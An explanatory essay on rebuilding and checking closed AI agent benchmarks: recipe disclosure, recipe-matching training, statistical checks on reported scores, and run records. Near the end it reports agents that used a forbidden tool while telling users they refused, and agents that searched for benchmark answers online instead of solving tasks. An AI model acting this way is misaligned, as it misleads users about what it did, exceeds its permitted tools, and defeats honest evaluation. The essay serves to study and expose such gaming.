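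A recipe also has to say how crashed runs are scored. Suppose an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs and crashes in six others. Its score is 60% if crashes count as failures, but 63.8% if the evaluator drops them. Gupta and colleagues count every crash as a failure, while Epoch AI usually makes sure no errors remain before it publishes a score.

The last detail is the rule for combining results. Pass^k is a stricter alternative to the pass@k measure described earlier, because all k attempts have to succeed instead of at least one. If c of n runs on a task are correct, then

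pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

In its second harness, DeepSWE-preview attempted each task five times. Across those runs, it solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once, and 15.5% every time.

### Testing a recipe: SAP's orchestration benchmark

Dhanyamraju and colleagues built a benchmark at SAP, a business-software company, and gave an unusually detailed recipe for it. The benchmark tests *orchestrators*, which are agents that receive business events, such as an equipment alarm, and assign the work to specialist agents. Its 208 scenarios contain 393 events and 1,051 expected calls to specialists. Orchestrators choose from fewer than ten specialists at the smallest scale and from 200 at the largest.

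The specialists are mock agents that use a language model to give out prepared information, but only if the orchestrator correctly identifies the relevant machine, order or customer. In one scenario, a user asks whether some equipment will last through a two-week production campaign. The mock agent at first describes only the equipment's current condition. The orchestrator has to notice that the forecast is missing and ask again.

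SAP withholds the original user stories, the workflow specifications, its internal agent catalog, the full instructions for each mock agent and the code, because they could reveal proprietary product information. Dhanyamraju and colleagues say the published material is enough to reproduce the "evaluation design" but not "to replay the proprietary benchmark exactly". They do not expect an outsider to get the same numbers. The table compares the published material with what an outsider would still have to guess or create.

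| Part of the recipe | What SAP provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Two drafting stages by a language model, each with human review; a template and examples | The source documents, the drafting model and the rejection rate |
| Environment | Names and descriptions of 200 specialists; the mock agents' shared prompt | The model behind the mock agents; full descriptions of their skills; nearly all the prepared answers |
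| Harness | Prompts for making plans, sorting events and running the step-by-step orchestrator | Prompts for checking results and revising plans |
| Model and settings | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, with temperature 0 by default | Run dates; the mock agents' settings |
| Limits and cost | A time limit for each event, with examples; tokens and cost per event | How many calls the planning orchestrator makes before it pauses to review its plan |
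| Grader | The judge's prompt and the scoring formulas | The version of Claude Haiku that acted as judge |
| Runs | Margins of error across scenarios | The number of runs per scenario |
| Exclusions | No stated exclusions | How the team treated crashed runs |
| Combining rule | Averages by scale and scenario type | How the scores for several events become one scenario score |

An outsider could use this material to build a benchmark of the same kind and test any orchestrator on it. Most of the work would be writing new scenarios and prepared answers, and the template shows what each one needs.

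However, an outsider who followed the instructions exactly would leave out the scenarios on which scores fell most. Dhanyamraju and colleagues tell outsiders to write scenarios of the five types in their appendix: complex, parallel, failure, steering and priority. The appendix does not list "simple" scenarios, which need only one to three specialists, although the main results include them. Scores on simple scenarios fell from 91–96% at the smallest scale to 36–54% at the largest.

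Duplicate descriptions in the published catalog might account for part of that fall. Three specialists that prepare customer cases have identical descriptions, and so do two that sort potential customers into groups. An orchestrator could lose marks for choosing the wrong one. The full skill descriptions might distinguish these agents, but SAP has not released them. Dhanyamraju and colleagues suggest that a larger and more confusable set of agents may explain the lower scores, though they note that the scenarios also differ between scales. A rebuild with 200 clearly different specialists might not show the same fall.

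An outsider also could not repeat SAP's comparison of two orchestrators. One plans the whole job in advance and revises the plan when necessary, while the other, called ReAct, chooses each step after seeing the last result. On failure scenarios at the largest scale, the planner scored 32% (with a margin of error of about 30 points) and ReAct scored 59% (about 27 points). These scenarios test how an orchestrator responds to an incomplete answer, and the planner's prompts for doing so are among those missing. An outsider who wrote better prompts could get a different result and still not know whether SAP's was right.

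The published formulas let outsiders find limits in the scoring. The main measure is the share of expected facts that appear in the final answer, so an orchestrator loses no marks for adding false facts. Another measure, recall, is the share of expected specialists that the orchestrator called, with each specialist counted once. In the equipment scenario, an orchestrator that never called a specialist a second time would still get full marks for recall, although its answer would lose marks for the missing forecast.

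### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

SAP's paper reports what its agents cost to run, as more papers should. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, the audit mentioned earlier, scores papers on five fields: the identity of the benchmark, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. A paper gets 1 for fully disclosing a field, 0.5 for partly disclosing it and 0 for not disclosing it.

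The eight agent papers averaged 0.38 and the four question-list papers averaged 0.66, but some papers scored far from these averages. AgentBench's paper scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts each type of failure. SWE-bench's paper scored 0.20, partly because it tested models directly and described no agent harness. None of the agent papers provided fingerprints for their packaged software or disclosed the cost of running the agents.

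The agent papers did worse mainly because they gave less information about cost, failures and the exact version of the benchmark. The audit suggests that the harness field, which does not apply to question lists, pulled the agent average down, but by the audit's own scores, removing that field would lower the average slightly, to 0.36.

Some of the single auditor's decisions also look inconsistent. One question-list paper got full marks for reporting the cost of training, while SWE-bench's paper got none for similar information. Giving the question-list paper zero as well would lower the question-list average to 0.59, so most of the gap would remain. The audit also covers only the papers that introduced these benchmarks, not how companies report scores today, and some of those papers date from before agent harnesses were common.

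### Recovering a missing harness

Outsiders can sometimes reconstruct details that a recipe omits. OpenAI published scores for gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, without fully describing the tools or harness used to produce them. The missing details seemed to matter a great deal, since a larger model in the same family had a published score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified but only 26% on a public leaderboard that used a different harness.

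Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, set out to reconstruct the original setup. In the leaderboard's logs, the larger model had tried 860 times to use an editing tool that the harness did not offer, so Mavrin suspected that it had learned to use this tool in training. To find other such tools, Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20b pieces of reasoning from earlier runs, with no list of tools, and recorded which tools it tried to use. When asked, the model also named more than 170 tools, but it had made most of them up, so Mavrin kept only those it both named and tried to use. Mavrin then built a harness that offered these tools and used the message format from the model's training.

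| Test | OpenAI's score | Mavrin's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, high reasoning | 60.7% | 60.4% | 56.2–64.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified, medium reasoning | 53.2% | 53.3% | 49.3–57.7% |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics), medium reasoning, with tools | 90.4% | 91.7% | 87.5–95.0% |

The match is good evidence that OpenAI's scores were achievable, but weaker evidence that Mavrin found the same harness, because the intervals are wide and Mavrin already knew the target scores. In the high-reasoning test, Mavrin also restarted runs that exceeded the model's context window until they produced a final answer, which may have raised the score. Mavrin did not do this in the medium-reasoning test, and that result was just as close to OpenAI's.

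Different harnesses can also produce the same score. Gupta and colleagues got 59.8% for gpt-oss-20b on SWE-bench Verified with their own general-purpose harness, and OpenAI's figure falls within their margin of error. Across all their models and benchmarks, their harness matched or beat 61 of 66 published scores. A carefully built harness can therefore often make up for a missing description of the original harness when the aim is to test whether a model can reach a certain score.

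Both teams had the models, the tasks and the graders, so they could run a harness and compare its score with the published one. Someone who rebuilds a closed benchmark cannot check a harness this way, so the owner has to supply the missing details.

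## How a published recipe can be used to train for the test

The details that let an outsider rebuild a benchmark also let a developer train for it. Suppose the company with 200 office tasks publishes its recipe. A developer follows it to make 5,000 new tasks from other documents and trains an agent on them. The agent never sees any of the 200 tasks, but its score on them may still rise. Part of the gain may come from getting better at office work, which the benchmark is supposed to reward. The rest may come from learning quirks of the procedure that don't help with office work, such as how its tasks are phrased or what its grader tends to accept. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) call this kind of training *recipe-matching* in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*.

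### Why checks for leaked items miss it

Contamination checks usually compare training data with individual test items. The chipmaker NVIDIA describes one such check in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Software first shortlists training samples that resemble a question from any of 30 benchmarks, in wording or in meaning. A language model then classifies each pair, counting copies, paraphrases and leaked answers as contamination but "style overlap" as harmless. When NVIDIA planted altered copies of tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, the language model caught 87.5% of them. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar comparison between 1,535 training tasks for agents and 3,251 test items.

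The developer's 5,000 tasks should pass both checks, because none of them copies a test item. They resemble the test only because the same procedure produced them, and examining any single task would not show that.

Researchers had already noticed that training on examples of a task can raise scores even when no test items have leaked. *Task Contamination* (2023) compared two models built on Meta's LLaMA. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Vicuna, whose training data included 33 examples of the task, beat LLaMA by 10.6%, while Alpaca, whose training data included none, beat it by 3.1%. The two models differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the gap.

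### Two training sets for one benchmark

Habibullah and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on MathNet-Retrieve, a *retrieval* benchmark, which tests whether a model can find the right document in a collection. The model gets a competition mathematics problem and has to find another statement of the same problem among 117,088 documents. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the correct documents by paraphrasing the problems, and it also wrote *near-misses*, which look similar but change the mathematics. The benchmark's three tiers differ in how heavily the paraphrase disguises the problem. Scores here are the percentage of queries for which the model ranks the correct document first.

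The researchers trained copies of one small model on two datasets. Each had 6,145 rows drawn from the same pool of source problems, and most rows contained a problem, an equivalent version and some near-misses.

- For the *recipe set*, they ran the benchmark's published prompt, almost word for word, through Qwen3-32B, a model from a different company. One language model judged which results to keep.
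- For the *algebra set*, they used algebra software to make small changes, such as renaming variables, and to check that the problem stayed the same. The software also found a counterexample for every near-miss. No language model took part.

They also trained a third model on rewrites from an unrelated prompt, which asked Qwen3-32B to adapt each problem for students at a different level. This set used the algebra set's near-misses. The table gives averages over eight training runs with different random seeds.

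| Test | Untrained | Algebra set | Unrelated prompt | Recipe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tier | 8.3 | 17.1 | 46.9 | 62.4 |
| Medium tier | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| Hard tier | 0.0 | 0.2 | 10.3 | 9.4 |
| Real duplicates, different languages | 84.7 | 56.5 | 78.0 | 66.3 |
| Real duplicates, same language | 62.4 | 51.3 | 39.2 | 46.3 |

On the easy tier, the recipe set beat the algebra set by 45.33 points. The recipe set had 1.7 times as many near-misses per row, but that doesn't explain the lead, because a second algebra set with as many near-misses per row as the recipe set scored about the same as the first.

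Leaked items also account for little of the lead. About a third of the rows in both sets contained a benchmark query, because a stray "Problem:" heading kept the researchers' exact-text filter from catching them. They estimate that the leak added 1.24 points to the lead. After they fixed the filter and retrained the models in three different ways, the lead was still between 43 and 45 points.

Most of the lead came from training on text written by a language model, regardless of the prompt. The unrelated prompt recovered 29.85 of the 45.33 points, and a second unrelated prompt recovered 22.15. Paraphrases made by translating problems into another language and back recovered only 1.76, though they stayed closer to the original wording. The researchers attribute the remaining 15 to 25 points, depending on the comparison, to the benchmark's own prompt.

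The exact wording of that prompt mattered less than this suggests. On the easy tier, a close paraphrase and a version in the voice of a coach writing a worksheet both scored five to six points higher than the original. The 15 to 25 points therefore seem to come from the kind of instruction, which a developer could work out without seeing the prompt.

### What happened on real duplicates

If the recipe set were simply better training material, it should also help with duplicates that no language model wrote. Habibullah and colleagues found olympiad problems that different countries had printed in different languages, which gave them 393 queries. They then measured how much of the benchmark lead failed to carry over:

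lead on the benchmark − lead on real duplicates = 45.33 − 9.74 = 35.59 points

The recipe set scored 15.47 points higher than the unrelated prompt on the easy tier but 11.77 points lower on these duplicates. Training on either the recipe set or the algebra set made the model worse at finding the duplicates than it was before.

Some of that damage could be lost ability in other languages, since all the training was in English. The researchers also tested 125 queries whose duplicates were in the same language, and the recipe set's lead over the algebra set disappeared there too. But the recipe set's score was not measurably different from the unrelated prompt's, and a test this small can reliably detect only gaps of about 12 to 14 points. So only the cross-language test provides evidence that the part of the gain due to the benchmark prompt fails to carry over.

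The recipe set's advantage is also mostly in ranking a correct document first. When a correct document anywhere in the top five counts, it leads the algebra set by only about seven points on both the easy tier and the cross-language duplicates. The model did learn something real from the recipe set, which beat the unrelated prompt by about seven points on a separate test with near-misses made by algebra software.

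The hard tier gives the clearest example of a score rising while an ability falls. A model trained on the unrelated prompt's rewrites, without near-misses, found 93.81% of the cross-language duplicates but scored 0.04% on the hard tier. Adding the algebra set's near-misses raised its hard-tier score to 10.30% but lowered its score on the duplicates by 15.79 points. A developer choosing between the two models by hard-tier score would have picked the one that was worse at finding real duplicates.

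### Mixed results on two other benchmarks

MELD tests whether a model can match mathematical statements written in the language of different subfields. Its makers never published the prompt behind the test, so Habibullah and colleagues reconstructed the procedure from its description. Training their small model on the results raised its score from 10.2% to 37.2%, about level with MELD's best published model, which is more than ten times larger. When they rewrote the reconstructed prompt, about 80% of the gain remained.

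However, the MELD training also improved the model's score on cross-language duplicates, from 84.7% to 90.7%, so most of the gain probably came from learning the skill that MELD is meant to measure. Still, keeping the prompt secret had not stopped outsiders from training for the test.

SABER-Math was harder to exploit. People wrote its documents, and a language model wrote only the short summaries that its makers use to find related problems. Training on imitations of the documents lowered the score, while training on summaries raised it by about 0.03, from 0.575 out of 1. Most of that gain remained when the researchers matched the amount of training.

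### Whether the result applies to agents

All three are retrieval benchmarks, so applying the result to agents is an inference. An agent gains little from imitating a writing style if its grader only checks the final state of a database. But many agent benchmarks use language models to write tasks, play customers or judge results, and a developer could train on imitations of any of these. A developer can also exploit scoring rules. For example, training against SAP's main measure could teach an agent to pad its answers, because the measure does not penalize false facts.

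The evidence is mixed on whether agents' gains carry over beyond what they were trained on. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that gains from training for SWE-bench don't consistently carry over to other coding tasks, even in the same software project. *Fara-1.5* (2026) describes building replicas of four websites that appear in WebVoyager, a benchmark for web agents. A model trained on the replicas did get better at using the live sites.

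In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,000 tasks from a simulated computer-parts retailer built by Surge AI. The model's pass rate on 150 unseen tasks from the same simulation rose from 25.4% to 36.8%, and its scores on three outside benchmarks rose by 4.5% to 7.4%. The outside gains show that the model learned something general. The larger gain on Surge AI's own test may come partly from learning how its tasks are constructed, but it could also reflect differences in difficulty between the tests.

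### The case for private content and public design

The recipe-matching result complicates a popular compromise, which is to hide the test and publish the method. Truong, Wang and colleagues argue for this compromise in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They divide a benchmark into *content*, which they would keep private, and *design*, which they would publish. Content is the questions, the answer key, and the rules for marking answers and combining marks. Design is a statement of what the benchmark measures, plus evidence that its scores reflect that ability.

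Truong and colleagues' argument for secrecy draws on economic models in which one party sets a reward and another decides how to earn it. In a 2018 model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, the evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. Suppose a leaderboard might weight accuracy and speed either 80–20 or 20–80. A developer who knew the weights could concentrate on whichever counted more, but one who didn't would have to work on both. Keeping the choice hidden can beat any open scheme if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. A model by Braverman and Garg also supports some randomness in scoring, and Truong and colleagues compare that randomness to a hidden test set that keeps changing.

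Secrecy can also backfire. Ghalme and colleagues showed that hiding a rule can make an evaluator's decisions less accurate, particularly when the evaluator doesn't know what participants think the rule is. In a model by Bechavod and colleagues, participants pool their results to work out a hidden rule, and groups with better information improve more. Truong and colleagues still conclude that secrecy is the better choice in most models when the aim is to stop gaming.

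Their main real-world example is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. When the US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software, it likewise keeps the test images private, even after many of the tests are over, but publishes its protocols, standard error measures and analyses of errors across demographic groups.

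Recipe-matching shows that this division leaves out the prompt that generates test items, which is neither a question nor evidence that the test works. A benchmark's owner could reasonably treat the prompt as part of the design and publish it. Hiding the test items would then offer little protection, since the MathNet training needed only the prompt and a supply of problems. Habibullah and colleagues even used their own data, rather than the benchmark, to choose which version of each model to keep.

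Truong and colleagues' reasoning suggests treating such a prompt as content. They classify the scoring rule of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, as content because a fixed public rule encourages developers to optimize for it. But they also say owners should publish scoring criteria, so it's unclear from their division how much of a grader to reveal.

The SAT and NIST tests are also less exposed to recipe-matching than a benchmark written by a language model. Nobody outside the College Board can produce thousands of its questions by running a prompt, and a company that trains on more photographs of faces for the NIST test mostly gets better at recognizing faces.

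The other half of the proposal, comparing benchmark scores with scores on real duplicates, is stronger. Truong and colleagues want owners to publish this sort of evidence, and the comparison exposed the problem with MathNet-Retrieve.

### What benchmark owners can do

Withholding the exact prompts makes exploitation harder but may not prevent it, as the MELD reconstruction shows. It also hinders outsiders who want to rebuild the benchmark honestly, because they need the same details. Similarly, a private seed hides the particular items, but developers can still learn the generator's patterns.

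To test the effect of changing the generator, Habibullah and colleagues rewrote the correct documents for 1,525 easy-tier queries and retested the existing models. The recipe set's lead over the algebra set fell from 45.64 points to 35.73 with the benchmark's own prompt and 28.33 with the coach's prompt. Its lead over the unrelated prompt fell from 14.29 points to 4.72 and 0.13, respectively. These are single runs, but they suggest that new prompts can remove much of the advantage specific to the old one, while leaving the larger advantage from training on any text written by a language model.

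A developer who guesses the new prompt can regain the advantage. On the documents from the coach's prompt, a model trained with that prompt beat the recipe set by 11.28 points. Rewriting the documents can also make the test harder, even with the original prompt and a model of the same name. When the researchers ran the original prompt through Gemini 3 Flash, the new documents shared far fewer words with the queries than the benchmark's own documents. The recipe set's score fell from 60.4% to 20.1% and the untrained model's from 7.1% to zero, so scores from before and after such a rewrite are not comparable. The researchers could not tell whether the benchmark's makers had used a different version of the model or different settings.

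Habibullah and colleagues recommend scoring every model on both generated and human-written tasks, and treating a much higher score on the generated tasks as a warning. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so it is more useful to compare models with each other. A model that leads by 20 points on generated tasks but has no lead on human-written ones deserves a closer look. SAP, which used a language model to draft its scenarios, could keep a separate set written entirely by staff. That set would have to be large enough to detect a meaningful gap. A controlled testing service could keep it private, but could not control what developers train on elsewhere.

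A benchmark's owner can measure how much recipe-matching raises scores by training a model on material from its own recipe and publishing the gain, along with any gain on human-written tasks. Readers could then judge whether a new model's lead is small enough for recipe-matching to explain. Habibullah and colleagues found no sign of this kind of training in the five public models they checked, so a large possible gain would not by itself be evidence that anyone had exploited it.

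Evaluators can give every model the same training before testing it, so that a developer's earlier practice matters less. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that on reasoning tasks the comparison can depend heavily on which training data the evaluator picks, and that specialist data is expensive. The method also requires permission to train the models, which outsiders often don't have for commercial ones.

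## Checking a reported score without access to the environment

Someone who cannot run a closed benchmark can still test its scores against whatever the owner has published. The table lists five checks, starting with those that need the least information.

| Check | What the reader needs | Problem it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The score and the numbers of tasks and runs | A miscount, or tasks that dropped out |
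| Sampling error | The same, and ideally pass-or-fail results for each task | A lead too small to mean much |
| Variation between runs | Scores from repeated runs | A result that depends on luck |
| Selection | The number of runs and versions the owner tried | A best result that the owner presents as a typical one |
| Run records | Saved logs, and ideally the grader | Wrong grades, shortcuts and unstated scoring rules |

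### Does the percentage match a whole number of tasks?

An agent passes a whole number of tasks, so only certain percentages are possible. On the invented benchmark of 200 office tasks, each task is worth half a point, so a single run could score 61.5% or 62.0%, but not 61.8%. A score of 61.8% might be right if the company averaged three runs, because 371 successes in 600 attempts rounds to 61.8%. In that case, the reader would learn that the company ran the benchmark more than once.

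This check can turn up small discrepancies in careful work. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of agent on business software: terminal agents that type commands, web agents that click through pages, and tool-use agents that choose from a fixed list of operations. The test included 192 tasks on GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. One agent's GitLab score is 45.2%, but no number of successes out of 192 gives that figure, since 86 make 44.8% and 87 make 45.3%. Ten of the twelve GitLab scores in the main results have the same problem, and each of the twelve fits a total of either 187 or 188 tasks. The twelve scores on another platform, ServiceNow, all fit the stated total of 330.

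A likely explanation is that four or five GitLab tasks dropped out of the calculation, perhaps because their runs crashed. The effect would be small. If a score of 71.3% means 134 of 188 tasks, the score on all 192 would be between 69.8% and 71.9%. Bechard and colleagues have published their tasks and code, so anyone can look for the missing tasks. With a closed benchmark, only the owner could explain the mismatch.

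The check works only when there are few enough attempts that some percentages are impossible. With 100 or more attempts, every whole percentage is possible, so the check cannot test the invented company's 62% and 55%, which come from 200 tasks. With 1,000 or more, every percentage to one decimal place is possible. The check also fails when graders give partial credit.

### How much could the choice of tasks matter?

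The 200 tasks stand in for all the similar office tasks that the company could have used, and a different 200 would have produced a somewhat different score. The *standard error* estimates how large such differences tend to be:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a pass rate is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of tasks the agent passed and n is the number of tasks. For agent A, this is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 200) ≈ 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it is 62% ± 6.7 points, or roughly 55% to 69%.

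The gap between the agents is less certain than either score, because both scores contribute error. Agent B's standard error is 3.5 points. If the two agents' results are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.4² + 3.5²) ≈ 4.9 points. The interval for the seven-point gap is then −2.6 to 16.6 points, so the scores alone do not rule out that B is as good as A.

But the two agents took the same test, and a task that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Suppose the company releases the results for each task, and they look like this:

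| | B passed | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| A passed | 98 | 26 |
| A failed | 12 | 64 |

The 162 tasks on which the agents had the same result do not affect the gap. If b is the number of tasks that only A passed and c the number that only B passed, the standard error of the gap is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(38 − 14² / 200) / 200 ≈ 0.030

The interval narrows to 7 ± 6 points, or about 1 to 13, and A's lead no longer looks like chance. This calculation needs only the four counts, so the company does not have to reveal anything about the tasks.

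Pairing the results reduces the margin of error less when two agents succeed on different tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, Bechard and colleagues' terminal agent solved 55 ServiceNow tasks that the web agent failed, while the web agent solved 51 that the terminal agent failed. The terminal agent's 1.2-point lead is well within the margin of error, which is 6.8 points if the results are treated as independent and 6.1 if they are paired. Although their scores are similar, someone who could always choose the right agent for each task would solve 89.1% of the tasks, over 15 points more than either agent alone.

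All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent, which is often untrue. The 330 ServiceNow tasks are ten versions each of 33 operations. The terminal agent failed every version of one operation, acting on the system as another user, because it never found a way to do this through commands. For a score near 80%, Bechard and colleagues give a standard error of 2.2 points on ServiceNow. If an agent always passed or failed all ten versions together, the benchmark would in effect have only 33 tasks, and the standard error would be 7.0 points. The right figure is between the two, and a reader can estimate it only if the owner says which tasks are versions of the same operation.

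### Would the same agent get the same score again?

An agent's score also varies between runs on the same tasks. Bechard and colleagues repeated two parts of their experiment three times for each kind of agent. The standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.4 points on ServiceNow with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 1.9 to 2.2 points on GitLab with GPT-5.4. Three runs give only rough estimates, but these are similar to the median of 1.5 points that Bjarnason and colleagues found for coding agents.

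The standard deviation of the difference between two single runs is √2 times that of one run. If one run has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, two runs of the same agent could easily differ by as much as six points. Bechard and colleagues found that the terminal agent beat the web agent on ServiceNow by 1.2 and 1.5 points with the two Claude models. Because scores vary between runs, they do not treat either lead as evidence that terminal agents are better.

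Cost is the main reason owners run so few repeats. One pass through Bechard and colleagues' full experiment cost about $8,650, so ten passes would have cost about $86,500. If an owner reports only one run, a reader can use the standard deviation from a similar benchmark as an estimate, but it would be rough, since standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 2.2 within one paper.

Readers should not add this variation to the sampling error for a single run. Each pass or fail already reflects both the choice of task and the agent's luck on it, so the standard error formula covers both. Sampling error measures how much the score could change on other tasks of the same kind, while variation between runs measures how much it could change if the owner ran the same tasks again.

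Runs with similar totals can also differ in which questions the agent gets right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, tested Leni, a commercial agent for business analysis, on GAIA, a public test of questions that require web searches and other tools. In four complete runs on the 53 easiest questions, Leni got 44, 43, 43 and 43 right. Even the two most similar runs differed on five questions, which Leni got right in one run and wrong in the other. A company that wants to know whether an agent will handle a particular job reliably needs the results for each task as well as the total.

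### Did the owner report the best of many tries?

When scores vary between runs, an owner can report the highest, and the resulting error can grow with the number of tries. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions of an agent and reports the best score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of σ, the best of three will be too high by about 0.85σ on average, the best of ten by about 1.5σ and the best of 50 by about 2.2σ. With a σ of 1.5 points, the best of ten is about 2.3 points too high on average.

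*Best-of* reporting can also make a system look better than an equally good one that had fewer candidate versions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares two systems with the same true performance and finds that reporting the best candidate's score inflated the result by 1.5 points for the system with three candidates and by 4.0 points for the one with 50. Using some tasks to compare the candidates and others to score them kept the error to 0.4 points or less.

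The best-known dispute over this practice concerns Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. The site did not require developers to publish every variant's score, so a developer could test many and release the one that did best. Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not measure how much Meta or anyone else had gained.

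In a small experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site.

LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. It puts the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that the gain disappears as users cast new votes. LMArena also rejected a simulation in which private testing added about 100 points, because the researchers had chosen the amount of variation arbitrarily. The simulation is weak evidence because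 the paper gives the gain as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

LMArena's point about margins of error does not answer the objection to best-of reporting, because a developer who may keep the higher of two scores benefits from such chance differences. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first public replies had skipped this issue.

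LMArena, now called Arena, has since changed how it labels such scores. It previously marked a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 new votes. Under the April 2026 policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, developers can still test several variants and receive the results privately. But if a developer tested a model anonymously before its release, Arena labels its score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

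New votes are a good remedy because they were not used to choose the winner. A closed benchmark with a fixed set of tasks does not produce new evidence this way. Its owner would have to choose a version and then run it again, preferably on tasks that were not used to choose it.

The top score on a leaderboard can be too high even if every developer submits a single honest run. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect for 14 benchmarks, using only a record of which agent passed which task. For SWE-bench Verified, they had results for 173 agents on 500 tasks. Their method works as follows:

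1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and find the agent with the highest score on them.
2. Measure how far that score exceeds the same agent's score on all 500 tasks.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times, take the average, and scale it down to allow for the larger size of the full benchmark.

The two agents tied for first place had scored 79.2%, and the method suggests that this was 0.9 points too high. That error is small, but it is larger than seven of the 13 increases in the leading score in 2025. Xu and colleagues put 13 agents in a top group whose order the benchmark could not determine. Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

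To test the method, they ranked agents on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They note that private benchmarks have the same bias, since it comes from chance and not from leaked tasks. The owner of a private benchmark could let outsiders make the correction by publishing the results for each task under an anonymous number. The method cannot detect runs that a developer never disclosed.

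If an owner does not disclose how many versions it tried, readers can still work out whether selection could explain a lead. With σ at 1.5 points, the best of 50 equally good versions would score only about 3.4 points too high, roughly half of A's seven-point lead. This estimate covers only luck, and a company could gain more by adjusting its agent after each attempt and keeping whatever raises the score on the same 200 tasks.

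### What run records add

The checks so far take each pass or fail as given, but run records let outsiders question those verdicts and the rules that turn them into a score. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None showed the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to its main score, and most dropped such runs without a visible count. The researchers also found 37 cases in which two sets of rules gave different success rates, costs or times for comparable work.

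They then took saved outputs and changed only the scoring rule.

| Saved outputs | Change in the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) | Pass every above-median entry, or only gold medals | 34.2% or 13.3% |
| Customer-service runs (τ-bench) | Check the final database, or the agent's tool calls | Scores move by 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
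| Code fixes by one model in two harnesses (SWE-bench Verified) | Count missing fixes as failures, or leave them out | A gap of 15.6 or 13.3 points |
| Answers to science questions (GPQA) | Use different programs to extract the answer | A difference of 1.0 point |

The MLE-Bench difference, 20.9 points, is the largest but also the least surprising, because a gold medal is a higher standard than an above-median entry. The τ-bench result is more worrying because both rules are reasonable ways to decide whether an agent completed a task, and a reader who saw only the scores would not know which one the evaluator had used. The small effect on science questions suggests that the choice of scoring rule affects agents' scores more than it affects simple question-and-answer scores.

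Masters and colleagues propose that evaluators publish a *rollout card* with each score (a rollout is a run). The card contains the scoring rule, a list of what the score leaves out, and the run records, which include the agent's actions, the environment's responses, the timing and any failures. Owners of confidential data can remove parts of the records or restrict access to them, as long as they note on the card what is missing and why.

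Outsiders can also use complete records to answer questions that the original evaluators never asked. Masters and colleagues reanalyzed a public set of runs from a safety test in which users asked agents to do harmful things. The agent's written reply was safe in 4,855 runs, but in 1,002 of these, about 21%, the agent had used a forbidden tool, usually while telling the user that it refused.

Reading the logs can also expose cheating and faulty harnesses. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000, and shared all the logs. With help from a language model, they found agents that had searched for the benchmark online instead of solving the task. They also found that one of their harnesses for τ-bench leaked test data to the agent, and they excluded the results of those runs.

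#### Why the records have to be complete

The verdict can change if an owner removes parts of a record. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 public runs of agents operating websites and desktop programs. Five benchmarks had marked these runs as failures. Two AI models judged every run from the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently reviewed 104 of the runs, including every run on which the models had disagreed.

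The reviewers concluded that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3%) were scored wrongly. In 16 of them, the agent had completed the task. For example, one benchmark failed an agent that had correctly listed the five book recommendations it was asked to find. In the other seven, the task was impossible or broken. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, one AI judge changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13. The judges also found fewer of the successes that had been marked as failures. One found 8 instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

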